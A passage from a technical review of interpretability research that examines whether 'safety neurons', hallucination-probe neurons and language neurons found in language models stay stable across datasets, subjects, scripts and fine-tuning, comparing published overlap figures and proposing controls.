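Many of these neurons are not specific to safety. When Chen and colleagues trained the models to be helpful instead of harmless, about 15,000 of the 20,000 helpfulness neurons were also among the 20,000 safety neurons. That is a Jaccard similarity of 0.60, compared with about 0.03 for random sets in Llama 2. They suggest that safety training often makes models less helpful because safety and helpfulness require different activations of the same neurons.

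### Ten datasets and four methods

Li and colleagues use the term "safety region" for any part of a model that controls safety behaviour, from single weights to whole layers. They propose three criteria for one:

- *Reliability:* changing the region changes how the model responds to safety-related requests.
- *Locality:* changing the region leaves the model's other abilities intact.
- *Convergent identifiability:* different safety datasets lead to the same region, even if they cover different kinds of harm.

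Earlier studies had tested the first two to some extent, but not the third. Li and colleagues therefore ran four published methods on several datasets each. Most of the tests used ten datasets of equal size, with 100 to 2,000 examples each, depending on the method. One was the dataset from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large public collection of harmful questions.

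The neuron-level method comes from *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which counts any row or column of an attention or feed-forward weight matrix as a neuron. A neuron's score for a request is how much the layer's output would change without that neuron. In the version Li and colleagues ran, a neuron enters the set only if it ranks among the top 1,000 in its attention matrix, or the top 2,000 in its feed-forward matrix, for each of 200 harmful requests.

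Two of the scores, SNIP and Wanda, apply to individual weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had used them earlier. The NLSR method selects weights in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the model itself. The table gives the IoU of all ten sets, before and after Li and colleagues removed components that also matter for harmless requests. The ranges cover three or four models per row and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs.

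| Method | Unit | Ten-set IoU | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weight | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Chance can't explain the higher figures. If ten random sets each contained 10% of all neurons, only one neuron in ten billion would be in all of them.

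Wanda's overlap is about twice SNIP's at the same cut-off, probably because its ranking can change less between datasets. Both methods score a weight by multiplying its size by a quantity measured on the data. In Wanda, all weights applied to the same input coordinate share that quantity, while SNIP uses a separate gradient for each weight. Wanda's higher overlap is therefore not evidence that it is better at finding the weights that matter for safety.

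The NLSR figures are hard to interpret because the method trains a new adapter for each dataset, and the internal coordinates of separate adapters need not correspond, much like the neurons of independently trained models. Unless every adapter started from the same initial values, an IoU of 0.01 may be poor evidence of whether the datasets agree.

The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a block of consecutive layers. Li and colleagues reproduced its first step, which finds the layers where a model begins to process harmful and harmless requests differently. These layers were nearly the same for all ten datasets. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results for the second step, which is supposed to find the block's exact boundaries. Different datasets also gave different boundaries.

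The neuron-level method selects a neuron only if it ranks highly for every request, which probably lowers the overlap. A neuron that ranks highly for 99.5% of harmful requests will do so for all 200 requests in a dataset only about 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the method will often select it with one dataset but not with another, even if both are samples of the same kind. A rule that required, say, 95% of requests would select this neuron almost every time.

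### Removing neurons that also matter for harmless requests

Recognising and refusing a harmful request also requires general abilities such as language comprehension, so Wei and colleagues used set difference to separate safety from general ability, or "utility". They ranked weights once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions with helpful answers, then took the top weights for safety and removed any that were also top weights for utility. Li and colleagues did the same for each of their ten sets, using one utility set for all ten.

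The effect on the neuron-level method was large:

| Model | Ten-set IoU | After removal | Common neurons that are also utility neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.62 | 0.16 | at least 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.19 | at least 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.17 | at least 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.14 | at least 82% |

The last column follows from the other two. Suppose that the ten Llama 2 sets contain 100 different neurons, 62 of which are in all ten. Removing one of these 62 lowers both the numerator and the denominator of the IoU, while removing any other neuron lowers only the denominator and so raises the IoU. Lowering the IoU to 0.16 therefore requires removing at least 55 of the 62, which leaves 7 common neurons out of 45.

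So the neurons found with all ten datasets are mostly neurons that the model also uses for harmless requests. This is to be expected, because the method doesn't use harmless requests when selecting neurons, and a neuron that matters for almost any English sentence will pass the test for every harmful one. Zhao and colleagues were aware of the problem. To keep a model safe during later fine-tuning, they trained only the safety neurons that didn't overlap with what they call foundation neurons.

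However, the drop to between 0.14 and 0.19 probably exaggerates how unstable the safety-specific neurons are. Neurons that score far above the cut-off for harmful requests are likely to pass it for harmless ones too. Removing these shared neurons then leaves a disproportionate number close to the cut-off, where the selection changes most from one dataset to the next. Some shared neurons may also be essential for refusing, so removing them may discard part of the refusal mechanism.

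Safety and utility seem to be more entangled in attention layers than in feed-forward layers. When Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for safety with the top 5% for utility in Llama 2 7B, the Jaccard similarity was higher in attention layers. This matters for the method of Zhao and colleagues because 77% of the neurons it selects in the same model are attention neurons.

### How the choice of datasets affects the IoU

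Li and colleagues also added the ten datasets to the comparison one at a time, using the sets of safety neurons for Llama 3 8B with the utility neurons removed. When they started with the original paper's dataset, the IoU seemed to level off, and the last of the nine samples lowered it by only 3.3%. They then reversed the order, and adding the original dataset last lowered the IoU by 23.7%, from about 0.25 to 0.19.

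Both orders end at 0.19, since the IoU of ten sets doesn't depend on their order. The first curve flattens because its last few datasets are samples from the same collection, so each adds little new information. A researcher who tried only that order could have concluded that the region converges, when the result only showed that samples from one source tend to give similar regions.

The reverse order doesn't rule out a stable core either, since the many-set IoU can keep falling even if all the sets share one. A plot of the number of neurons common to all sets would be more informative. If a core exists, that number should level off above zero, even when the new datasets come from different sources.

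Comparing the neuron sets in pairs shows the same split between sources. The Jaccard similarity between the original dataset's set and each sample's set was at least 0.10 lower than the similarity between any two samples' sets. To see whether a difference in meaning could explain this, Li and colleagues converted the requests into embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) and compared the average embedding of each dataset. The averages for the nine samples were almost identical, and the average for the original dataset was slightly different.

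They then built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs, violence or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning produced more similar sets, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations are based on only five categories, which give ten pairs, and the weaker ones aren't statistically significant. For the neuron-level method, with twelve categories and 66 pairs, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. At 0.28, similarity in meaning accounts for only about 8% of the variation in overlap.

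This makes it doubtful that the original dataset stands out in the neuron-level test because of the subject of its requests. Requests from different sources can also differ in length, phrasing and grammar. Any of these differences could push a neuron below the cut-off for a single request, which is enough to exclude it. Rewriting the same requests in different styles would show how much these differences matter.

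### A probe with 90% overlap

*NeST* uses linear probes to select feed-forward neurons, then trains only those neurons to make the model safer. It reads the outputs of the matrices G and U separately, so each neuron corresponds to two coordinates. For each prompt, it takes each coordinate's highest value across all tokens, because harmful intent may be apparent in only a few words. It then trains a probe for each layer and matrix to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and keeps the coordinates whose probe weight is positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

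If the weights were normally distributed, this rule would select about 0.13% of coordinates, and two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard similarity below 0.001.

*NeST* tests stability in ten text models. One test changes only the probe's random seed. The other keeps the harmless prompts and the probe's configuration the same but changes the harmful prompts, which come from the CatHarmfulQA dataset in one run and the LLM-LAT collection in the second. The table gives the Jaccard similarity for five of the models and the average across all ten.

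| Model | New seed | New harmful dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.905 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Phi-4 | 0.684 | 0.917 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.694 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.859 | 0.843 |
| Average of ten models | 0.768 | 0.902 |

In nine of the ten models, all except Gemma 7B, a new seed changes the set of neurons more than a new harmful dataset does. On the scale from chance (0) to repeat overlap (1), new datasets average about 1.17. *NeST* nevertheless concludes from the high overlap between datasets that the neurons reflect a general recognition of harmful requests, and attributes the lower overlap between seeds to neurons that are near the threshold or redundant.

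A value above 1 should not occur if the seed varies in both tests, because new data would add to the variation between seeds. The value therefore suggests that both runs in the dataset test used the same seed. If so, 0.90 measures how much the set changes when only the harmful prompts change, and repeating the whole analysis with new data and a new seed should give a lower overlap.

### Why the two studies disagree

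Some of the gap arises because *NeST* compares two sets, whereas Li and colleagues compare ten at once, which gives a lower figure for the same degree of agreement. Ten sets with a pairwise Jaccard similarity of 0.902 would have a joint IoU of about 0.65 if all ten shared a fixed core and no two shared any other neurons, or about 0.59 if each relevant neuron were equally likely to be missing from any set. Li and colleagues describe figures in this range as low to moderate overlap.

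Qwen2.5 7B is the only model in both neuron-level tests, and it has the lowest overlap between datasets in both studies. Its similarity of 0.839 in *NeST* corresponds to a ten-set IoU of 0.40 to 0.51 under the same two assumptions, and Li and colleagues measured 0.48. The two studies therefore don't clearly contradict each other before utility neurons are removed. However, this comparison covers only one model, and nine of the ten datasets came from one collection, which makes agreement easier.

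With neurons that respond to any text removed, the ten-set IoUs of 0.14 to 0.19 correspond to a typical Jaccard similarity between two sets of roughly 0.45 to 0.74, still well below 0.90. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because *NeST* also tries to exclude such neurons by training its probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The shared harmless prompts could explain part of that gap. The weights of a simple linear probe depend on the difference between a neuron's average activation on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. If there are equally many of each, and activations vary by a similar amount on both, half of the sampling error in that difference comes from the harmless prompts. In the *NeST* test, both datasets share this half of the error.

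Some of the overlap may also come from the harmless prompts. They are taken from Natural Reasoning, a dataset of questions that require reasoning, so a probe can partly succeed by distinguishing such questions from other requests. Neurons that reflect this difference would be selected with either harmful dataset, even if they have nothing to do with harm.

A shared seed can also increase the agreement. A probe's weights usually start at small random values, and plain gradient descent changes them only in directions along which the training examples differ. If a layer has more coordinates than there are prompts, part of the random starting values remains in the final weights. Two probes with the same seed share that part, even if they are trained on different data. This is an inference from how such probes work, and *NeST* doesn't report a test of it.

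The two methods also use different selection criteria. *NeST* uses probe weights, which reflect all prompts together, so a few unusual prompts have little effect, while the method of Zhao and colleagues can exclude a neuron because of a single request. *NeST* examines only feed-forward layers, whereas the other method selects mostly attention neurons. If safety and general ability are easier to separate in feed-forward layers, as the results of Wei and colleagues suggest, some of the higher overlap in *NeST* may be genuine.

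An experiment could settle most of this by varying the harmful prompts, the harmless prompts and the seed independently. The key comparison would be between two probes that share none of the three. If their overlap stayed near the 0.77 found when only the seed changed, the choice of prompts would hardly matter, but a much lower overlap would mean that much of the agreement came from shared prompts. Another control would replace the harmful prompts with requests on a harmless subject, such as cooking, and keep the reasoning questions as the contrast. Any "safety neurons" that this control also selected would not be specific to safety.

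Running both methods on the same ten datasets, using the same formula and reporting attention and feed-forward layers separately, would show how much the choice of method matters.

### A core with fuzzy edges, or no fixed region

These results may mean that models have a stable core of safety neurons without a sharp boundary, so that each analysis would find most of the core and a different selection of borderline neurons. Li and colleagues mention this possibility, and the layers in which models begin to separate harmful from harmless requests were stable across all their datasets. Research on several languages offers some support. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) interprets a moderate overlap between languages as a shared core plus language-specific neurons, and reports that adjusting neurons found in one language can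 improve safety in others. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) defines its shared neurons as those found in both English and another language.

The results for different thresholds in *NeST* are also consistent with this. After safety training, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average with a threshold of two standard deviations, 1.1% with three and 3.7% with four. Neurons just below the usual threshold of three therefore seem useful for safety too, although a larger set also gives the training more parameters to adjust.

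If this account is right, neurons far above the threshold will appear in nearly every set, and most of the neurons that differ between sets will be close to it. Neither study reports how far those differing neurons were from the threshold, although both must have produced the scores needed to check.

The alternative is that no region specific to safety exists independently of the dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that the safety mechanism may be spread across the model and depend on the input, so that different harmful requests involve different neurons. They also suggest that other neurons may take over if a region is held fixed. A large share of the common neurons also matter for harmless requests, and Chen and colleagues found that safety and helpfulness neurons overlap. Both findings support this alternative. Zhao and colleagues found that safety neurons for different languages typically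 overlap by less than 30%.

High overlap between probes would not refute this alternative, because a probe can find neurons that recognise harmful text without finding those that produce a refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head of Llama 2 7B, and more than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. They warn that such accuracy doesn't show that a head is responsible for safe responses.

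The evidence so far is stronger for a stable core of neurons than for a core specific to safety. Ten datasets yield many of the same neurons, but at least four fifths of these also matter for harmless requests. It is still unclear whether the rest form a fixed group, partly because Li and colleagues studied only English data and models of moderate size. They say their results diagnose how consistent the methods are and do not refute the methods' practical uses. A set of neurons can be a good target for safety training even if another dataset would have yielded a different set.

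## Do different subjects and languages use different neurons

When the neurons found with two subjects or two languages barely overlap, the method may be unreliable, or the model may use different neurons for each. Li and colleagues interpreted the low overlap between safety datasets as a sign of an unreliable method. Vaddi and Vaddi argue that hallucination probes trained on one subject fail on others because the model uses different neurons. Only a comparison with the repeat overlap can distinguish the two explanations, because an unreliable method also finds different neurons when someone reruns it on the same subject.

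### Do hallucination probes work on other subjects?

Gao and colleagues found that their trivia-trained H-Neuron probes also work on biomedical questions. Average accuracy across the six models fell from 78.8% on trivia to 71.4% on biomedical questions, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that the neurons capture general patterns of hallucination rather than quirks of one dataset.

Vaddi and Vaddi reached the opposite conclusion in 2026. They tested each of their probes on all six subjects, which gives 180 combinations across five models. The table shows the average AUROC over the five models when they answer directly.

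| Subject | Task | Answer format | Probe trained on this subject | Probes trained on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Trivia questions | Free text | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | Identifying the holding of a court case | Five options | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | Judging the sentiment of a financial text | Three options | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | School science questions | Four options | 0.802 | 0.590 |
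| Morality | Judging everyday actions | Two options | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Code | Spotting vulnerable code | Two options | 0.585 | 0.515 |

The probes' average AUROC is 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28%, but guessing gives 0.5, so the probes lose 78% of their advantage over guessing. Code does not explain the drop, since the averages without it are 0.82 and 0.59.

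Cavus and colleagues also tested transfer between their three question sets, TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. All six transfers beat guessing, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The average AUROC was 0.827 within a dataset and 0.726 across datasets, so the probes lost about 31% of their advantage over guessing. The corresponding loss for Gao and colleagues is about 26%, measured by accuracy rather than AUROC.

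Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. Both studies that found good transfer used questions with short factual answers in free text, so the task hardly changed when the subject did. In the study by Vaddi and Vaddi, the task and the answer format changed along with the subject. Vaddi and Vaddi also counted both wrong sentiment labels and invented facts as hallucinations, although these are different kinds of error.

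In Vaddi and Vaddi's data, probes transferred best between law and science. Probes trained on law reached 0.698 on science, and probes trained on science reached 0.722 on law. In Mistral 7B the figures were 0.873 and 0.845, close to the results within each subject. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects depend on structured logical reasoning. A shared format could also explain the transfer, because these are the only two datasets with four or more answer options. The two datasets with two options, morality and code, don't show such a link, but this is weak evidence against the format explanation because the code probes barely work even on code.

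An experiment could separate the effects of subject and format by asking the same trivia, legal and scientific questions in both free-text and multiple-choice form. If a probe trained on free-text trivia worked on free-text legal questions but not on multiple-choice trivia, format would matter more than subject.

### Probes that predict the wrong way round

Some probes did much worse than guessing on subjects they weren't trained on. On moral judgements, a probe trained on code in Nemotron-Mini-4B had an AUROC of 0.210, and a probe trained on law in Phi-3.5-mini had an AUROC of 0.256. Small samples don't explain scores this low. With 66 responses, half of them wrong, an uninformative probe would typically score within about 0.07 of 0.5.

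Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons that predict errors in one subject predict correct answers in another, and that the two subjects involve opposing mechanisms. A simpler possibility is that the probe tracks which answer the model gave. Suppose a model often flags harmless code as vulnerable but rarely misses a real vulnerability. Most of its errors would then be "yes" answers, and a probe could predict them from neurons that are active when the model answers "yes". If 90% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones are "yes", this probe would have an AUROC of 0.70. On moral questions where 10% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones are "yes", the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.30.

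The Nemotron result looks more like this than like a hallucination mechanism. The probe scored only 0.563 on code, which it was trained on. Reversing its predictions on moral judgements would give 0.790, so its neurons carry far more information about errors in moral judgement than about errors in code. Breaking errors down by answer would be a quick way to test this explanation, but the study doesn't do this.

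Vaddi and Vaddi argue that a difference between neurons is stronger evidence than a difference in behaviour, because differences in behaviour could come from prompt formats and answer options. But these also change a model's activations, so comparing neurons doesn't remove their influence.

### Why transfer and overlap can disagree

The reversed predictions also show why failed transfer doesn't prove that two subjects use different neurons. A probe is a set of neurons with a weight for each. If neuron A predicts errors in one subject and correct answers in another, probes trained on the two subjects may both include A but give it opposite weights. The sets then overlap completely, yet each probe does worse than guessing on the other subject.

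Probes can also transfer between datasets without sharing any neurons. Cavus and colleagues found no neuron in common between the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets, but the NQ-Open probe scored 0.809 on BioASQ, and the BioASQ probe scored 0.646 on NQ-Open. A probe transfers if its neurons still help predict errors in the new dataset. Many neurons can do this, but the L1 penalty selects only a few from among correlated alternatives, and the sets overlap only if it selects some of the same neurons in both datasets.

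A probe that transfers to a new dataset may still be useless in practice without adjustment. The BioASQ probe's balanced accuracy was 0.502 on TriviaQA and 0.500 on NQ-Open. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on right and wrong answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe still ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not, but it probably puts nearly all answers on the same side of its threshold because activations are generally higher or lower on the new dataset. A third transfer, from NQ-Open to BioASQ, has the same problem, with a balanced accuracy of 0.540.

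A probe may therefore fail to transfer for at least three reasons: the two subjects use different neurons, they use the same neurons but need different weights, or the probe was detecting something other than hallucination from the start. A researcher could test the first by keeping the neurons selected on one subject and retraining only their weights on the other. If the retrained probe works much better than one trained on random neurons, the selected neurons matter for both subjects.

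Comparing the sets directly would also help. Vaddi and Vaddi don't report the overlap between subjects, but they could compute it from their existing sets and compare it with the average Jaccard similarity of 0.467 they found between seeds.

### How much overlap is attainable?

Cavus and colleagues report both the overlap between datasets and a repeat overlap from bootstrap samples of each dataset. In the table, the attainable overlap for each pair of datasets is the average of their two bootstrap figures, and the last column shows the observed overlap as a share of it. Chance overlap is close enough to zero to ignore.

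| Datasets | Neurons in each set | Shared | Jaccard | Attainable | Share of attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and BioASQ | 10 / 8 | 4 | 0.286 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| TriviaQA and NQ-Open | 10 / 4 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| BioASQ and NQ-Open | 8 / 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |

The neurons found with trivia questions and those found with biomedical questions therefore show about half the agreement that the method could be expected to reach, or 0.61 of it when measured with Dice instead of Jaccard. A large part of the gap between their Jaccard similarity of 0.286 and a perfect score of 1 comes from the method's own instability.

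The attainable overlap is only approximate, because bootstrap samples share many examples but each contains fewer distinct ones than the full dataset. A better reference would split TriviaQA in half and compare the neurons found on one half with those found on the other half and on a BioASQ sample of the same size.

Overlap across the three pairs doesn't simply follow subject. TriviaQA and NQ-Open both contain general-knowledge questions, yet their sets share one neuron, while those of TriviaQA and BioASQ share four. Signal strength may matter more, since a weak signal makes the selection noisier and detection was weakest on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.628 in the main experiment.

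The NQ-Open set also has only four neurons. If each had a 25% chance of being in the BioASQ set, there would still be a 32% chance that none of them were. An overlap of zero therefore doesn't show that the two datasets have nothing in common.

Cavus and colleagues describe the result as partial sharing. TriviaQA and BioASQ have four neurons in common, including L16, N4146, while TriviaQA and NQ-Open have only L26, N3593 in common. No neuron appears in all three sets. Because most of these neurons have close substitutes, Cavus and colleagues suggest that even the recurring ones may only represent larger groups. Comparing those groups between datasets would be more informative than comparing the individual neurons that an L1 probe happened to select.

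### Mathematics, code and ordinary text

The evidence that a model uses different neurons for different datasets is clearer when the datasets differ more. Wang and colleagues developed *RACE*, which ranks neurons by how consistently they contribute to a layer's output. They applied it to Qwen3 4B with mathematics problems, Python programming problems and Wikipedia text, and selected the same share of neurons in every layer. They studied feed-forward neurons and "attention neurons", which are coordinates of the combined output of a layer's attention heads.

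The table gives the IoU of all three sets, averaged over layers, next to the value for random sets of the same size.

| Share selected per layer | Attention | Feed-forward | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.264 | 0.085 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.249 | 0.110 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.258 | 0.137 | 0.004 |

An IoU of 0.085 for three sets implies more sharing than it may seem. The top 1% of a feed-forward layer in this model is 97 neurons, and between 12 and 21 of them are in all three sets, depending on how many neurons are in exactly two. For attention, between 9 and 13 out of 26 are in all three.

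The feed-forward neurons that *RACE* selects seem to depend on the kind of text. Sampling noise is probably not the main reason for the low feed-forward figure, because *RACE* averages each neuron's score over 98,560 token positions for the programming problems and 705,426 for the mathematics problems, although positions within one answer aren't independent. The method's settings also matter little, since the top 1% stayed almost the same (Jaccard similarity of at least 0.98) when Wang and colleagues varied the prior assumptions behind the scores over a wide range.

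The neurons also affect the model's performance selectively. Wang and colleagues removed neurons that ranked highly on Wikipedia from the code ranking, then switched off the top 1% of the remaining feed-forward neurons in each layer:

| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems used for selection | 82.3 | 3.2 |
| Other Python problems | 83.5 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 94.4 | 85.4 |
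| Competition mathematics | 87.3 | 75.1 |
| General knowledge | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| Expert-level science | 45.5 | 52.5 |

Performance collapses on Python problems that were not used to select the neurons, which suggests that these neurons matter for Python in general. Mathematics performance drops somewhat, and general knowledge is unaffected. An unreliable selection would probably not produce this pattern, so the low overlap in feed-forward layers reflects at least some real specialisation.

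Without the Wikipedia filter, however, switching off just five of the top code neurons in each feed-forward layer raised perplexity by 264% on the programming problems and by 741% on Wikipedia. Some of the highest-ranked "code neurons" are therefore at least as important for ordinary prose. Researchers need to apply such a filter before calling a subject's top neurons specific to that subject.

The filter works less well for attention neurons. Switching off those that remained after filtering did little harm specific to code or mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention neurons serve many kinds of text, so the filter also removes many of those that matter for the target subject. This fits the higher overlap in attention layers. The difference is also a reason to report the two kinds of neurons separately, since a pooled figure would depend on how many of each a method selects.

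However, programming problems and Wikipedia differ in more than subject. Code contains brackets, indentation and a small set of keywords, and neurons that respond to these could be essential for writing Python without helping to solve programming problems. The scoring also differed, since *RACE* used the model's own output for mathematics and code but existing text for Wikipedia.

Another experiment shows how narrow a "subject" can be. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 Python statements containing comprehensions, a compact way of building lists and similar objects, and used them to select ten neurons per layer, which they switched off. The number of solutions with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16 on one set of problems and from 36 to 14 on another. Switching off neurons selected with general programming problems reduced the numbers only to 44 and 33.

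The sample outputs include garbled code, such as a list expression without its loop, so some of the drop is damage to the model's ability to write comprehensions. The paper presents the drop as a change of style that largely preserves correctness, but its pass rates cover only solutions that still use a comprehension.

### Does overlap predict generalisation between tasks?

If two tasks depend on the same neurons, training on one might improve the other. Leng and Xiong used gradient scores to select the top 10% of neurons in Llama 2 7B for each of twelve tasks, such as detecting paraphrases and summarising news. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the average score on six classification tasks from 87.7 to 76.0, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it to 84.8. Training only the selected neurons raised the untrained model's average on these tasks from 53.3 to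 83.2, while training random neurons raised it to 54.8.

Leng and Xiong then varied the share of task neurons they trained. As the share grew, performance on tasks not used in training generally rose, and so did the overlap between the neurons for those tasks and the neurons for the trained tasks. They conclude that overlap is strongly associated with generalisation but doesn't guarantee it.

This comparison can't show that overlap helps, because larger sets overlap more even by chance. Training more neurons also gives the model more parameters to adjust, which may itself improve performance on new tasks. A better test would keep the set size fixed and check whether pairs of tasks with more overlap also show more generalisation.

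Leng and Xiong's single-task results also suggest that sharing neurons between tasks can reduce performance. When they trained on three classification tasks together, performance peaked at 70% of the task neurons and then declined. When they trained on each task separately, performance kept improving. They attribute the decline to interference, in which different tasks pull the same parameters in different directions.

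### Language or script?

Languages offer a cleaner test than subjects because the same sentence can be written in different ways. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* uses this to find out what "language neurons" respond to. It selects neurons with LAPE, which looks for neurons active in only one or a few languages, then repeats the selection after changing the text in one of two ways.

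The first change uses a program to convert sentences in nine languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean, to Latin letters without changing the words or their order. A neuron that responds to Hindi as a language should be selected with either script. The second change shuffles the words within each sentence, which keeps the script and vocabulary but destroys the grammar.

Changing the script altered the set of neurons far more than shuffling the words did. The sets for the original and the romanised text had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, while shuffling the words left an overlap of about 0.60. Even removing accents and other marks from the romanised text changed a large part of the set.

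The shuffled text shows how much the set changes when the script stays the same, so its overlap of 0.60 can serve as a baseline. The overlap between scripts is about 18% of that baseline in the smaller model and 42% in the larger one. These percentages are rough because the shuffling experiment used additional text collections, and more text usually makes a selection more stable.

One objection is that the models may simply not understand romanised text. The study therefore had them translate both versions into English and scored how close the translations were in meaning to a reference (higher is better). The results for Llama 3 8B vary widely:

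| Language | Original script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The paper concludes that poor understanding of the romanised text can't explain the low overlap. This conclusion is convincing for Russian and Bulgarian, but not for Korean and Japanese, where the model understands little of that text. For Chinese, romanisation also removes information, since many characters have the same Latin spelling.

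The selection rule also explains part of the result. LAPE compares languages with each other, and the study romanised all the non-Latin ones at once. In the original text, a neuron that responds to Devanagari letters distinguishes Hindi and Marathi from the other languages, so LAPE selects it. Once every language is in Latin letters, that neuron no longer distinguishes them, and others replace it among the most selective 1%. A neuron that responds to Hindi in both scripts may exist but rank too low to be selected. The result shows that the neurons that best separate languages depend heavily on script, but not that the model lacks neurons for the language itself.

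Some of the neurons selected with both scripts seem to reflect the language. The study tested how well each neuron's average activation predicts properties of a language, such as its family, syntax and sound system. Neurons found with both scripts predicted these better than neurons found with only one. Neurons that were still selected after the words were shuffled showed no such advantage.

Interventions support the link to script. The study switched off the neurons it had found with both normal and shuffled Hindi text. In Llama 3 8B, this more than quadrupled perplexity on Hindi, while switching off random neurons raised it by 2%. In Llama 3.2 1B, it made the model put Latin letters in the middle of Hindi words or switch to English. These neurons therefore help the model keep writing in the right script.

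Low overlap between two languages' neurons is thus a poor measure of how differently a model processes the languages. Two languages with different scripts will have different LAPE neurons even if the model handles their grammar in the same way. The same is true of subjects, since legal, medical and programming texts also differ in vocabulary and format.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

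In 2021, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons, which in their study are coordinates of a token's vector. Within one dataset, the sentences for a neuron often had an obvious theme, so the neuron seemed to encode a single simple concept, but with another dataset the same neuron seemed to encode a different one. They attribute this partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset, and recommend testing each interpretation on several.

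This illusion can make high overlap as misleading as low overlap. A neuron found using both mathematics and code may still respond to something different in each, such as equals signs in one and variable names in the other. Checking this requires looking at the neuron's activations on both datasets together, not just its position in two lists.

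## What happens to located neurons when a model is fine-tuned

Neurons keep their indices during fine-tuning, so a researcher can look up L16, N4146 in both the old and the new version of a model, but it may not do the same thing in both. Developers update models often, and if the relevant neurons changed each time, they would have to rebuild a neuron-based monitor after every update.

In one study, a base model and its instruct version share as few as 8.5% of their selected neurons. In another, the importance of neurons before and after fine-tuning correlates at 0.97. The two studies used different tests, so both results could be true of the same model.

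### Four tests for change

Researchers can select neurons again in the fine-tuned checkpoint and compare the two sets. This shows whether the method still selects the same neurons, but a difference could come from a change in the model or from the method's own instability. To separate the two, researchers need to compare the overlap between checkpoints with the overlap between repeated runs on each checkpoint. The labels can also change, because in hallucination studies they depend on which questions the model gets wrong, and fine-tuning affects that. If the instruct model declines questions on which the base model guessed, the two probes learn from different examples and may select different neurons even if every neuron behaves as before.

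Another option is to run both checkpoints on the same text and correlate each neuron's activation or importance between them. This involves no selection rule, so near-ties at the cut-off don't matter. However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the top neurons are the same, and the test covers only the text used. A neuron that now responds differently to chat messages can look stable on encyclopedia articles. Correlating activations also misses changes to a neuron's output vector, or to how later layers use that vector, if the neuron still responds to the same inputs. Comparing weights directly can miss changes in a neuron's behavior too, because a neuron with unchanged weights behaves differently if earlier layers send it different inputs.

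A researcher can also run the original probe on the fine-tuned model without retraining the probe. If it still works, the original neurons still carry the information, but a new search might not select them, since many different sets of neurons can carry the same information. If the probe fails, the neurons may still carry the information, because a probe can fail when its threshold no longer fits the new activations.

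Finally, researchers can intervene on the old neurons in the new model by switching them off, amplifying them or retraining them. Only this test measures how the neurons affect the model's behaviour, but it requires the model to show that behaviour. A base model rarely refuses anything, so switching off "refusal neurons" there will have little effect whatever their role. Researchers also need to compare any effect with the effect of the same intervention on random neurons.

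### Selecting again after fine-tuning

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, selected neurons separately in the base and instruct versions of two small models. They scored each neuron by the difference between its average activations on two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless requests, and kept the 200 with the largest absolute difference. They did the same for two factual tasks, recalling capital cities and matching verbs to subjects. The table shows how many neurons the base and instruct sets share, and what fraction of each set is in the model's last three layers.

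| Task | Llama 3.2 1B: in common | Last three layers (base / instruct) | Qwen2.5 3B: in common | Last three layers (base / instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 17 (8.5%) | 82% / 87% | 28 (14%) | 73% / 58% |
| Capitals | 29 (14.5%) | 89% / 87% | 58 (29%) | 62% / 69% |
| Verb agreement | 39 (19.5%) | 81% / 83% | 24 (12%) | 63% / 58% |

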